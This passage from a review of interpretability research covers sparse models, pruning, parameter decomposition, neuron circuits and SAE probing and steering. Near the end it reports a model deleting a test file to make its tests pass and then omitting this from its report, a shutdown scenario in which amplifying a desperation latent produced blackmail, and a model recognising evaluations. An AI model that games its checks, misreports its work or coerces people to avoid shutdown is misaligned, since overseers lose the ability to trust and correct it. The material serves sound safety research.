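The following checks are in a sensible order, because failing an early one makes the later results harder to interpret.

1. See how often the replacement model gives the original's answer without added error terms, and how much of the graph's influence comes from error nodes.
2. Compare how the replacement and the original respond to small changes at the layers the mechanism passes through. Include a baseline, such as the model's most active neurons, since nobody knows what the ideal score is.
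3. Trace the same prompt with another type of transcoder, or one trained from a different random seed. If a cross-layer graph runs straight from the tokens to the answer, a per-layer graph may reveal a missing step.
4. Intervene on the original model and look for effects at least two steps away. Researchers should choose the layer, the strength and the expected result in advance, and let attention respond in some of the tests.
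5. Block the signal between two proposed steps. If the layers are only repeating the same feature, the behaviour should survive. If the later layer needs the earlier result, it should fail.
6. Test new prompts on which a rival mechanism predicts a different answer. An invented licence, for example, can help to separate grammar from memorisation.

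## Training or decomposing models so that less is left unexplained

Many of the gaps described so far appear because researchers explain an ordinary model through a substitute that captures only part of it. They can try to avoid this by training a model that is easier to read, by splitting an existing model's weights into simpler parts, or by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. These approaches do not rely on a dictionary of latents, but each can still produce an incomplete circuit.

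### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and they gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many dimensions, so training tends to produce simpler units.

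The researchers then looked for circuits for 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations. They gave every node an on-off switch and searched for the fewest nodes that kept the task loss low. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Switched-off nodes stayed at their average activation. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

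A sparse model and a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) predicted Python code about equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller for the same loss on a task.

One circuit decides whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
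2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not adequately compensate for its loss. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes kept the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

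A second circuit led to a more demanding test. The model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, a flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, while a nested list with two in 40 tokens averages 0.05. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score, because the error was predicted from the circuit and had not been used to find it.

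The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and on harder tasks concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

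To study an existing dense model, the team trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other type. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but not that they process it the same way.

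### What pruning can find in a model

In 2026, Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, which looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the complete models were doing.

One task was to follow a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". Drori changed the required answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required answer with a probability above 95%. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so pruning did distinguish the two tasks to some extent. But a model with 3,000 nodes has roughly 10⁷² subsets of 30, and with so many to choose from, pruning can find one that produces behaviour the model never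 shows.

Pruning also changed what individual nodes did. In the complete model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit contained nothing to direct this head's attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes were strongly active only on names. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements after pruning but not before.

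The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should complete with "him" to match the first name. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender.

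Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the correct answer when the names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of those prompts. Researchers could not tell which rule a circuit used from its performance on the original prompts.

Part of the problem comes from normalisation, which divides the final vector by a factor that grows with its length. Suppose this vector has length 10, and 20 nodes each add 0.2 in the direction of the correct answer. Their total of 4 becomes 4/10 = 0.4 after normalisation. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes and the vector shrinks to length 1, their total of 0.4 becomes 0.4/1 = 0.4, so the two nodes seem to contribute as much as all 20 did. With the original factor, they would contribute only 0.4/10 = 0.04.

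When Drori held the normalisation factors at their original values, circuits were much larger at the same loss. These circuits worked better on names of the same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. Freezing these factors therefore removes one way for a circuit to look better than it is, but it does not make the search reliable.

These failures are evidence against the pruning more than the training. Drori's search rewarded only a low loss and a small circuit, so nothing in it favored circuits that preserve the model's own steps. The nodes it kept also did more than they had in the full model because everything around them had changed. Neither problem shows that the sparse model itself is hard to understand. But the 16-fold difference in circuit size also depends on pruning, so researchers would need to measure it again with a search that rewards faithfulness.

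We also can't infer from Drori's results how often OpenAI's circuits are wrong. Drori set removed activations to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while OpenAI replaced them with averages. With averages, the circuits for the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes, and Drori later suggested that they might have been more faithful.

### Making an existing model sparse

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, offer a cheaper way to get sparse weights. They approximated each weight matrix of GPT-2 small as the product of two sparse matrices:

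W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. Researchers can ablate these units one at a time, much as they can ablate individual neurons.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices gave a loss of 3.90, and fine-tuning the nonzero values then reduced it to 3.44. A model trained with sparse weights from the start had a loss of 3.45 with about the same number of nonzero weights. Converting GPT-2 took 20.6 million tokens of text, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used for sparse training.

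Yan and colleagues also compared the two models' circuits on four tasks. On indirect object identification and Docstring, ablating the circuits of the model trained sparse had almost no effect or improved performance. The converted model's circuits were necessary on all four tasks. But about a third of the weights in both models were nonzero, far more than in OpenAI's sparsest models, so this comparison may not apply to those.

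Fine-tuning saves data, but it makes the sparse version a replacement for GPT-2, so researchers would have to test the sparse version's circuits on the original model before treating them as explanations of it.

### Describing single weights

If sparse training makes a model's weights meaningful, researchers should be able to describe some of them without choosing a task or pruning anything. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this by ablating one MLP weight at a time and finding the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each meant to predict where the weight matters.

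To score a program, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the program predicted it mattered. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, but keeping it in the predicted places raises the loss only to 2.001. The program has then recovered 90% of the effect. Keeping the weight only in the other places should recover almost nothing. A weight passed if its best program scored at least 75% on the first test and at most 25% on the second. The researchers also rejected programs that selected more than half of all tokens.

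The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the programs and the share that passed reliably on ten new samples.

| Model | Original text | New samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because they have the same architecture and training text. It supports the claim that sparse training makes weights easier to describe, and doesn't depend on the pruning method that Drori criticised. The exact percentages are less certain, because the pass rate for the same model varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the programs.

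A weight that passes this test is still only partly explained. One weight in OpenAI's model matters when the current token is "import" or "from", but the program that predicts this doesn't describe what the weight does there. Most of the successful programs used a single token. The method would probably miss a weight whose role depends on meaning or a long stretch of text, so some of the weights that failed may have a simple role that these programs can't express.

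### Splitting a model's weights into parts

Parameter decomposition describes a model's weights as a sum of simpler parts, without changing the model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) called the first version of this method impractical because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. The paper introduced a version that needed less computation, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a complete small language model.

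The method writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent, which reads the direction v and writes the direction u. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact. Training tries to meet four demands:

- The subcomponents should add up to the original weights, with as small a remainder as possible.
- As few as possible should be needed on any given input.
- It should be possible to remove the others in any combination, completely or partly, without changing the output.
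- Each subcomponent should do as little as possible.

To meet the third demand, a second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength and one with an importance of 0 can be set anywhere from 0 to full strength. The 2025 version chose these strengths at random. The 2026 version also searches for the strengths that do the most damage, and training adjusts the decomposition to withstand them.

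Because parts are removed in every combination, two parts with large effects that cancel out can't be mistaken for unimportant ones. This also discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies. With SAEs and transcoders, each copy can be active on its own few inputs while the others stay off. With this method, the unneeded copies may be on at any strength, so they would distort the output.

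Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these had an average importance that was more than negligible, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

They then repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many subcomponents available. The number that were important at least once in a million tokens stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, but transcoders used almost every latent they were given. The earlier figure of 10,000 subcomponents uses a looser cut-off. The stable count suggests that the number of parts reflects something about the model and not only the size of the dictionary, although it doesn't show that each part is correct.

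The next table shows how well the subcomponents reproduced the model's predictions without the remainder Δ.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 |
| All | 2.72 |
| All, with unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The subcomponents the method counts as important therefore leave out a substantial part of what the model learned later.

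The gap was larger when the researchers searched for the worst ablation, changing only the strengths of less important subcomponents. They measured the KL divergence between the original model's output and the output after these changes. After 20 search steps, it was 0.83, which means that tokens that were likely under the original model had typically become about 2.3 times less likely. It was 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, enough to make those tokens tens of billions of times less likely. Changing certain combinations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore still destroy the output.

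The model may still not use those parts, because a strong enough search can make thousands of tiny effects add up when they would normally cancel out, which breaks even an accurate decomposition. The researchers limited this by making the search choose one set of strengths for a whole batch of text, and they argue that complete resistance to the search would not be desirable. But nobody has established how much resistance an accurate decomposition should have, so it is hard to say how much of the damage is due to missing parts.

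The method has a clear advantage in attention layers, which transcoders leave unexplained. In the second layer, one subcomponent on the query side and one on the key side together made the model attend to recent tokens. Removing their interaction eliminated this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. The mechanism was spread across several heads, so studying each head separately would have revealed only parts of it.

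Subcomponents can still be polysemantic. Bushnaq and colleagues found signs that some took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the direction the subcomponent reads and the other when it pointed the opposite way. In ratings by language models, subcomponents were about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored subcomponents with an importance below 0.1.

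Their subcomponents also reproduced the model more accurately than transcoders with a similar number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested both on the same objectives, but the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training.

Some evidence suggests that subcomponents help with editing. The researchers changed how the model predicts emotions by rewriting part of its weights by hand. In a hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuning the same model worked better through a single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. Both are small demonstrations on one small model. Yan and colleagues had less success with the method on GPT-2 small. When they used it to replace a single matrix, the model's predictions never became as accurate as they were with the alternatives tested.

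In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say that damaging ablations seemed important for finding which subcomponents the model's answers depended on. They think this casts some doubt on subnetworks that others found with more lenient tests.

### Going back to neurons

Neurons are already part of the model, so using them to explain it requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Researchers moved away from them partly because neurons are polysemantic and partly because circuits made of neurons seemed too large. In Marks and colleagues' experiments on verb agreement, for example, neuron circuits were far larger than circuits made of latents.

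Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that such comparisons used the wrong neurons. Earlier studies counted the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, where the neurons' signals are already mixed together. The team used the neurons' own activations instead, which made circuits for verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B about 100 times smaller.

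They also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes through the model. Their method, RelP, holds the nonlinear steps at their values on the current prompt and needs only one pass. With both changes, a circuit of about 200 neurons kept almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating those neurons removed almost all of it. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller for the same performance.

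Arora and colleagues measure "completeness" by ablating the circuit, but this mainly tests whether the circuit is necessary. The circuit could still leave out a part that helps only when the circuit is present, because the ablation would disable that part too.

The team then traced how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

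Anthropic had reached a less favourable conclusion about neurons. While developing their transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues compared them with a model that kept only its most active neurons and set the rest to zero. They chose this test because strong activations are usually easier to interpret. The thresholded neurons did worse.

Arora and colleagues reply that this test selected neurons by how active they were, not by how much they affected the answer, and the two can differ greatly. They add that Anthropic did not report what happens when its own tracing method uses neurons instead of latents. Ameisen and colleagues say that tracing through neurons can give useful insights, but they found cross-layer transcoders enough of an improvement to justify training them.

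The two results are compatible, because a model could have small neuron circuits for many tasks and still need most of its neurons for ordinary text. Anthropic wanted a small set of interpretable activations that could replace the MLP layers on any text. Transluce wanted the neurons that matter for one narrow task, and the rest of the model could still supply whatever else the task needs.

Small neuron circuits also don't remove the problem of polysemantic labels. The "say Austin" group includes a neuron whose description is "words ending in 'un'", and the "Dallas" group includes one that responds mainly to Houston. These neurons may well help produce "Austin", but their names in the diagram describe only the part of their activity that fits this prompt. Every node in a neuron circuit is a real part of the model, whereas a transcoder leaves some of the computation in unlabeled error nodes,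 but more of the neuron labels may be wrong or incomplete.

The connections among a small set of neurons can also be complicated. When the researchers started from the 1,000 most important neurons for verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 edges to keep just over 80% of the model's performance. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Like the original attribution graphs, their method treats attention weights as fixed, so it can't explain them.

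## Deciding what an incomplete explanation can be used for

An explanation with gaps can still be good enough for a particular purpose. The table lists five uses, the evidence each one needs, and how a gap in the explanation would affect that use.

| Use | Evidence needed | Effect of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | A lead that someone can test | Researchers overlook some leads |
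| Detecting a named concept | Accuracy on labelled examples, compared with a simple probe | The detector misses some cases |
| Editing a behaviour | The edit changes its target and little else | The edit is weak or has side effects |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Correct predictions where a rival explanation fails | Some predictions are wrong |
| Ruling out a hidden mechanism | A limit on what the unexplained part could do | The mechanism may be in the unexplained part |

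### Why ruling out a mechanism is different

For the first four uses, researchers can test the result directly, without knowing what the explanation left out. They can run a detector on labelled examples to see whether it misses cases, and they can measure any side effects of an edit. Their results hold only for inputs similar to the ones they tested.

The claim that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users is about the whole model, including the parts nobody has explained. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that such a mechanism exists, and they search for it and find nothing. If the search finds a real mechanism with probability r and never gives a false alarm, the chance that one exists is now

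0.1(1 − r) / [0.1(1 − r) + 0.9]

This chance is 1.1% if r is 90% and 5.3% if r is 50%. If the search would rarely find the mechanism, the chance stays close to 10%. A failed search is therefore reassuring only if researchers can show that r is high, which requires a bound on what the search could miss.

The proofs of Gross and colleagues provide this bound but are hard to extend to large models. Explained variance does not provide it, because a small part of an activation can control the model's answer, as the Jacobian lens experiments showed.

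### Suggesting where to look

A hypothesis needs the least support, because a later experiment will test it. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are best suited to generating hypotheses. Other methods may work better when researchers already know which concept they want, but an SAE can turn up candidate concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as an unexpected source of bias in a model's outputs.

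Anthropic's researchers use SAEs in this way. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the team typically starts with a transcript of worrying model behavior, then looks for important latents that were active. It can then use those latents to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. But even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, and many concern syntax or particular words.

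One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before applying the SAE. In one example, a model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE were about numbers and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the averaged version was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

The averaged version also loses detail. When a language model had to pick out one turn from ten using only that turn's latents, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged version and 95% with the ordinary one.

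### Detecting a concept that researchers can name

If researchers can collect labelled examples of a concept, a simple probe usually detects it better than an SAE. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors for 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma 2 models. The measure was the probability that a detector scores a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Linear probes averaged 0.940 and SAE latents 0.695.

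The concepts came from published descriptions of the latents, so many of those descriptions must have been poor guides to when the latents were active. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose a latent for each concept, the SAE score rose to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted the words in each text scored 0.914, so the task did not require much insight into the model.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs in four conditions where they expected SAEs to help: fewer examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts. Using 113 classification datasets, they found that probes trained on SAE latents did better than ordinary logistic regression on some datasets but worse on average in all four conditions.

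The researchers also simulated someone who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Under normal conditions, adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. The simulated person chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets.

Irrelevant latents explain some of the failures. The researchers tested a probe for the phrase "living room" on text in other languages. One of its eight latents was for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the probe's score by 0.024.

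### Editing a behaviour

The best-known success in editing is SHIFT, a method that Marks and colleagues tested on a classifier with a known gender bias. The classifier used Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

The researchers traced a circuit of 67 latents and read the texts that activated each one. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession, many of them related to gender, and set those 55 to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows its accuracy for whichever of the four groups it classified worst.

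| Classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 random latents | 24.4% |
| After removing the 55 chosen latents | 76.0% |
| After also retraining on the biased data | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.9% |

The random control shows that the choice of latents mattered. The circuit didn't need to be complete, because the balanced test would have revealed any serious remaining bias. SHIFT also didn't need labelled examples that separated gender from profession, although the person judging the latents had to know which signals were irrelevant.

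SHIFT's advantage over other methods is less clear. Shi and colleagues note that removing latents raised worst-group accuracy in Gemma-2-2B only from 18.2% to 50.0%, although retraining then brought it to 92.9%. A classifier built from hand-chosen keywords reached 67.7% in Pythia and 86.7% in Gemma. Nobody compared SHIFT with removing a direction trained to detect gender. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extended the experiment to Gemma-2-9B and got results similar to SHIFT's using a different method to find the circuit.

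SAEs did much worse at steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a concept. In AxBench, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. SAE latents averaged 0.165, compared with 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt.

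Good detection did not lead to good steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but scored only 0.098 for steering.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar mismatch among latents. One latent was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if completing "primary school". They therefore amplified each latent on a neutral prompt and kept it only if the words it was supposed to promote became more likely. The table gives the steering scores for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

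| Test | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's SAE result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues' rerun, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues' rerun, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| AxBench's prompting result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selection accounts for most of the improvement at layer 20 but only about a quarter at layer 31, where the rerun alone more than doubled the score. The averages for selected latents also leave out every concept whose latent failed the test, so they measure how well steering works when a suitable latent exists. Someone who needs to steer a particular concept may not have one.

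Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled latents by matching their activity to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts. Their steering method scored close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but prompting still did better. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products. In AxBench, stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions, which supports this view.

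### Predicting what an edit will do

As with neurons, we often can't predict what changing a latent will do from a description of when it is active. For example, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two latents that respond to the word "green" and promote words related to green. When they asked a Claude model for the colour of grass, suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

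The latents' connections explained the difference. The first connected to later latents for naming colours, while the second connected to latents for the hexadecimal codes that represent colours in software. The researchers therefore predicted that the second latent would matter if they asked the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

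To test this more widely, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, suppressing only one of the latents changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents by how likely they were to be the right one, and the researchers converted the right latent's place into a score:

normalised rank = (place − 1) / (number of latents − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

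| Information about each latent | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the right latent would come third on average by chance. A score of 0.457 corresponds to an average place of 2.8, and 0.355 to 2.4. Connections helped, but the predictions were still poor, and ten groups is a small sample. The task was also easier than a real investigation, where there may be no candidate that has an effect.

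Goel and colleagues applied the same idea to a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several latents related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation. Amplifying that latent made the model resort to blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect. This result shows what the latent can cause when amplified, but not how much it affects the model at its normal strength.

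### What an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview found and missed

In 2026, Anthropic used interpretability in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. In one task, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it. It then reported that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion.

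An SAE latent related to knowingly breaking rules was active as the model deleted the file. This suggests that the model knew the deletion was against the rules, which its final report would not have revealed. In its later assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic likewise concluded that the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

The researchers also wanted to know whether Mythos Preview was thinking about how someone would grade its work. It never mentioned grading, and they found no SAE latents that indicated it was thinking about grading. But they also used a second method, which produces written explanations of a model's activations, and these explanations referred to a possible grader on about 10% of the tokens. One mentioned a worry about being penalised for deleting tests.

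Anthropic was inclined to trust the second method and suspected that its SAEs had missed the concept, perhaps because they were too small. The written explanations are not conclusive either. The instructions had mentioned a reward for making the tests pass, so explanations based partly on guesses from context might also mention grading.

If Anthropic had used only SAEs, it might have concluded that the model's reasoning did not involve a grader. Using two methods reduces this risk, but both could still miss the same thing.

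### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether they should still try to explain models completely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Olah and other researchers at Anthropic argued that they should. They suggested that someone who could list all of a model's features might be able to show that it would never deliberately deceive people.

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the somewhat less demanding goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

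Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind moved away from complete reverse engineering in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they argue for judging methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen to track progress towards a real safety goal. They had spent much of 2024 researching SAEs and measuring progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, but found it unclear what a smaller error meant in practice. They learned more by testing whether SAE probes worked better on unfamiliar data, and the probes mostly did not.

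Their main example is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly suppressed the recognition, so the true rate could be higher. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

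Some critics think that judging research by its immediate usefulness will discourage important discoveries. One comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later reply, also defends the slower approach of seeking real understanding and betting that it will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance.

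Google DeepMind's researchers accept that ambitious work might succeed with more time, and they do not say it should stop. They also support curiosity-driven research if researchers eventually test what they learn on a concrete task. But proxy tasks cannot settle whether a model has a hidden mechanism, because a tool that cannot detect the mechanism could give the same results on models with and without it.

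Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the aim of complete reverse engineering more firmly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a model's behaviour emerges from too many interactions to be reduced to a mechanism a person could understand, and that researchers should study higher-level patterns instead. Google DeepMind's researchers agree that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach, but think partial understanding has already produced useful tools.

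The evidence is mixed. Gao and Gao's work on in-context learning supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, because hundreds of attention heads that seemed negligible alone had a substantial effect together. So does AxBench, in which a simple difference between average activations outperformed SAE latents at both detection and steering. But OpenAI's sparse models contained circuits small enough for researchers to use them to predict an unexpected error, although those models were far smaller than commercial ones.

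Methods that study higher-level patterns can also miss hidden mechanisms. For example, a probe trained on known examples of deception may miss a kind of deception that those examples did not include.

The companies differ less in practice than in their stated aims. Anthropic carried out the Sonnet 4.5 assessment that Google DeepMind presents as exemplary pragmatic research. In 2026, Anthropic was still using incomplete tools to investigate particular behaviours while it worked on more complete ones.
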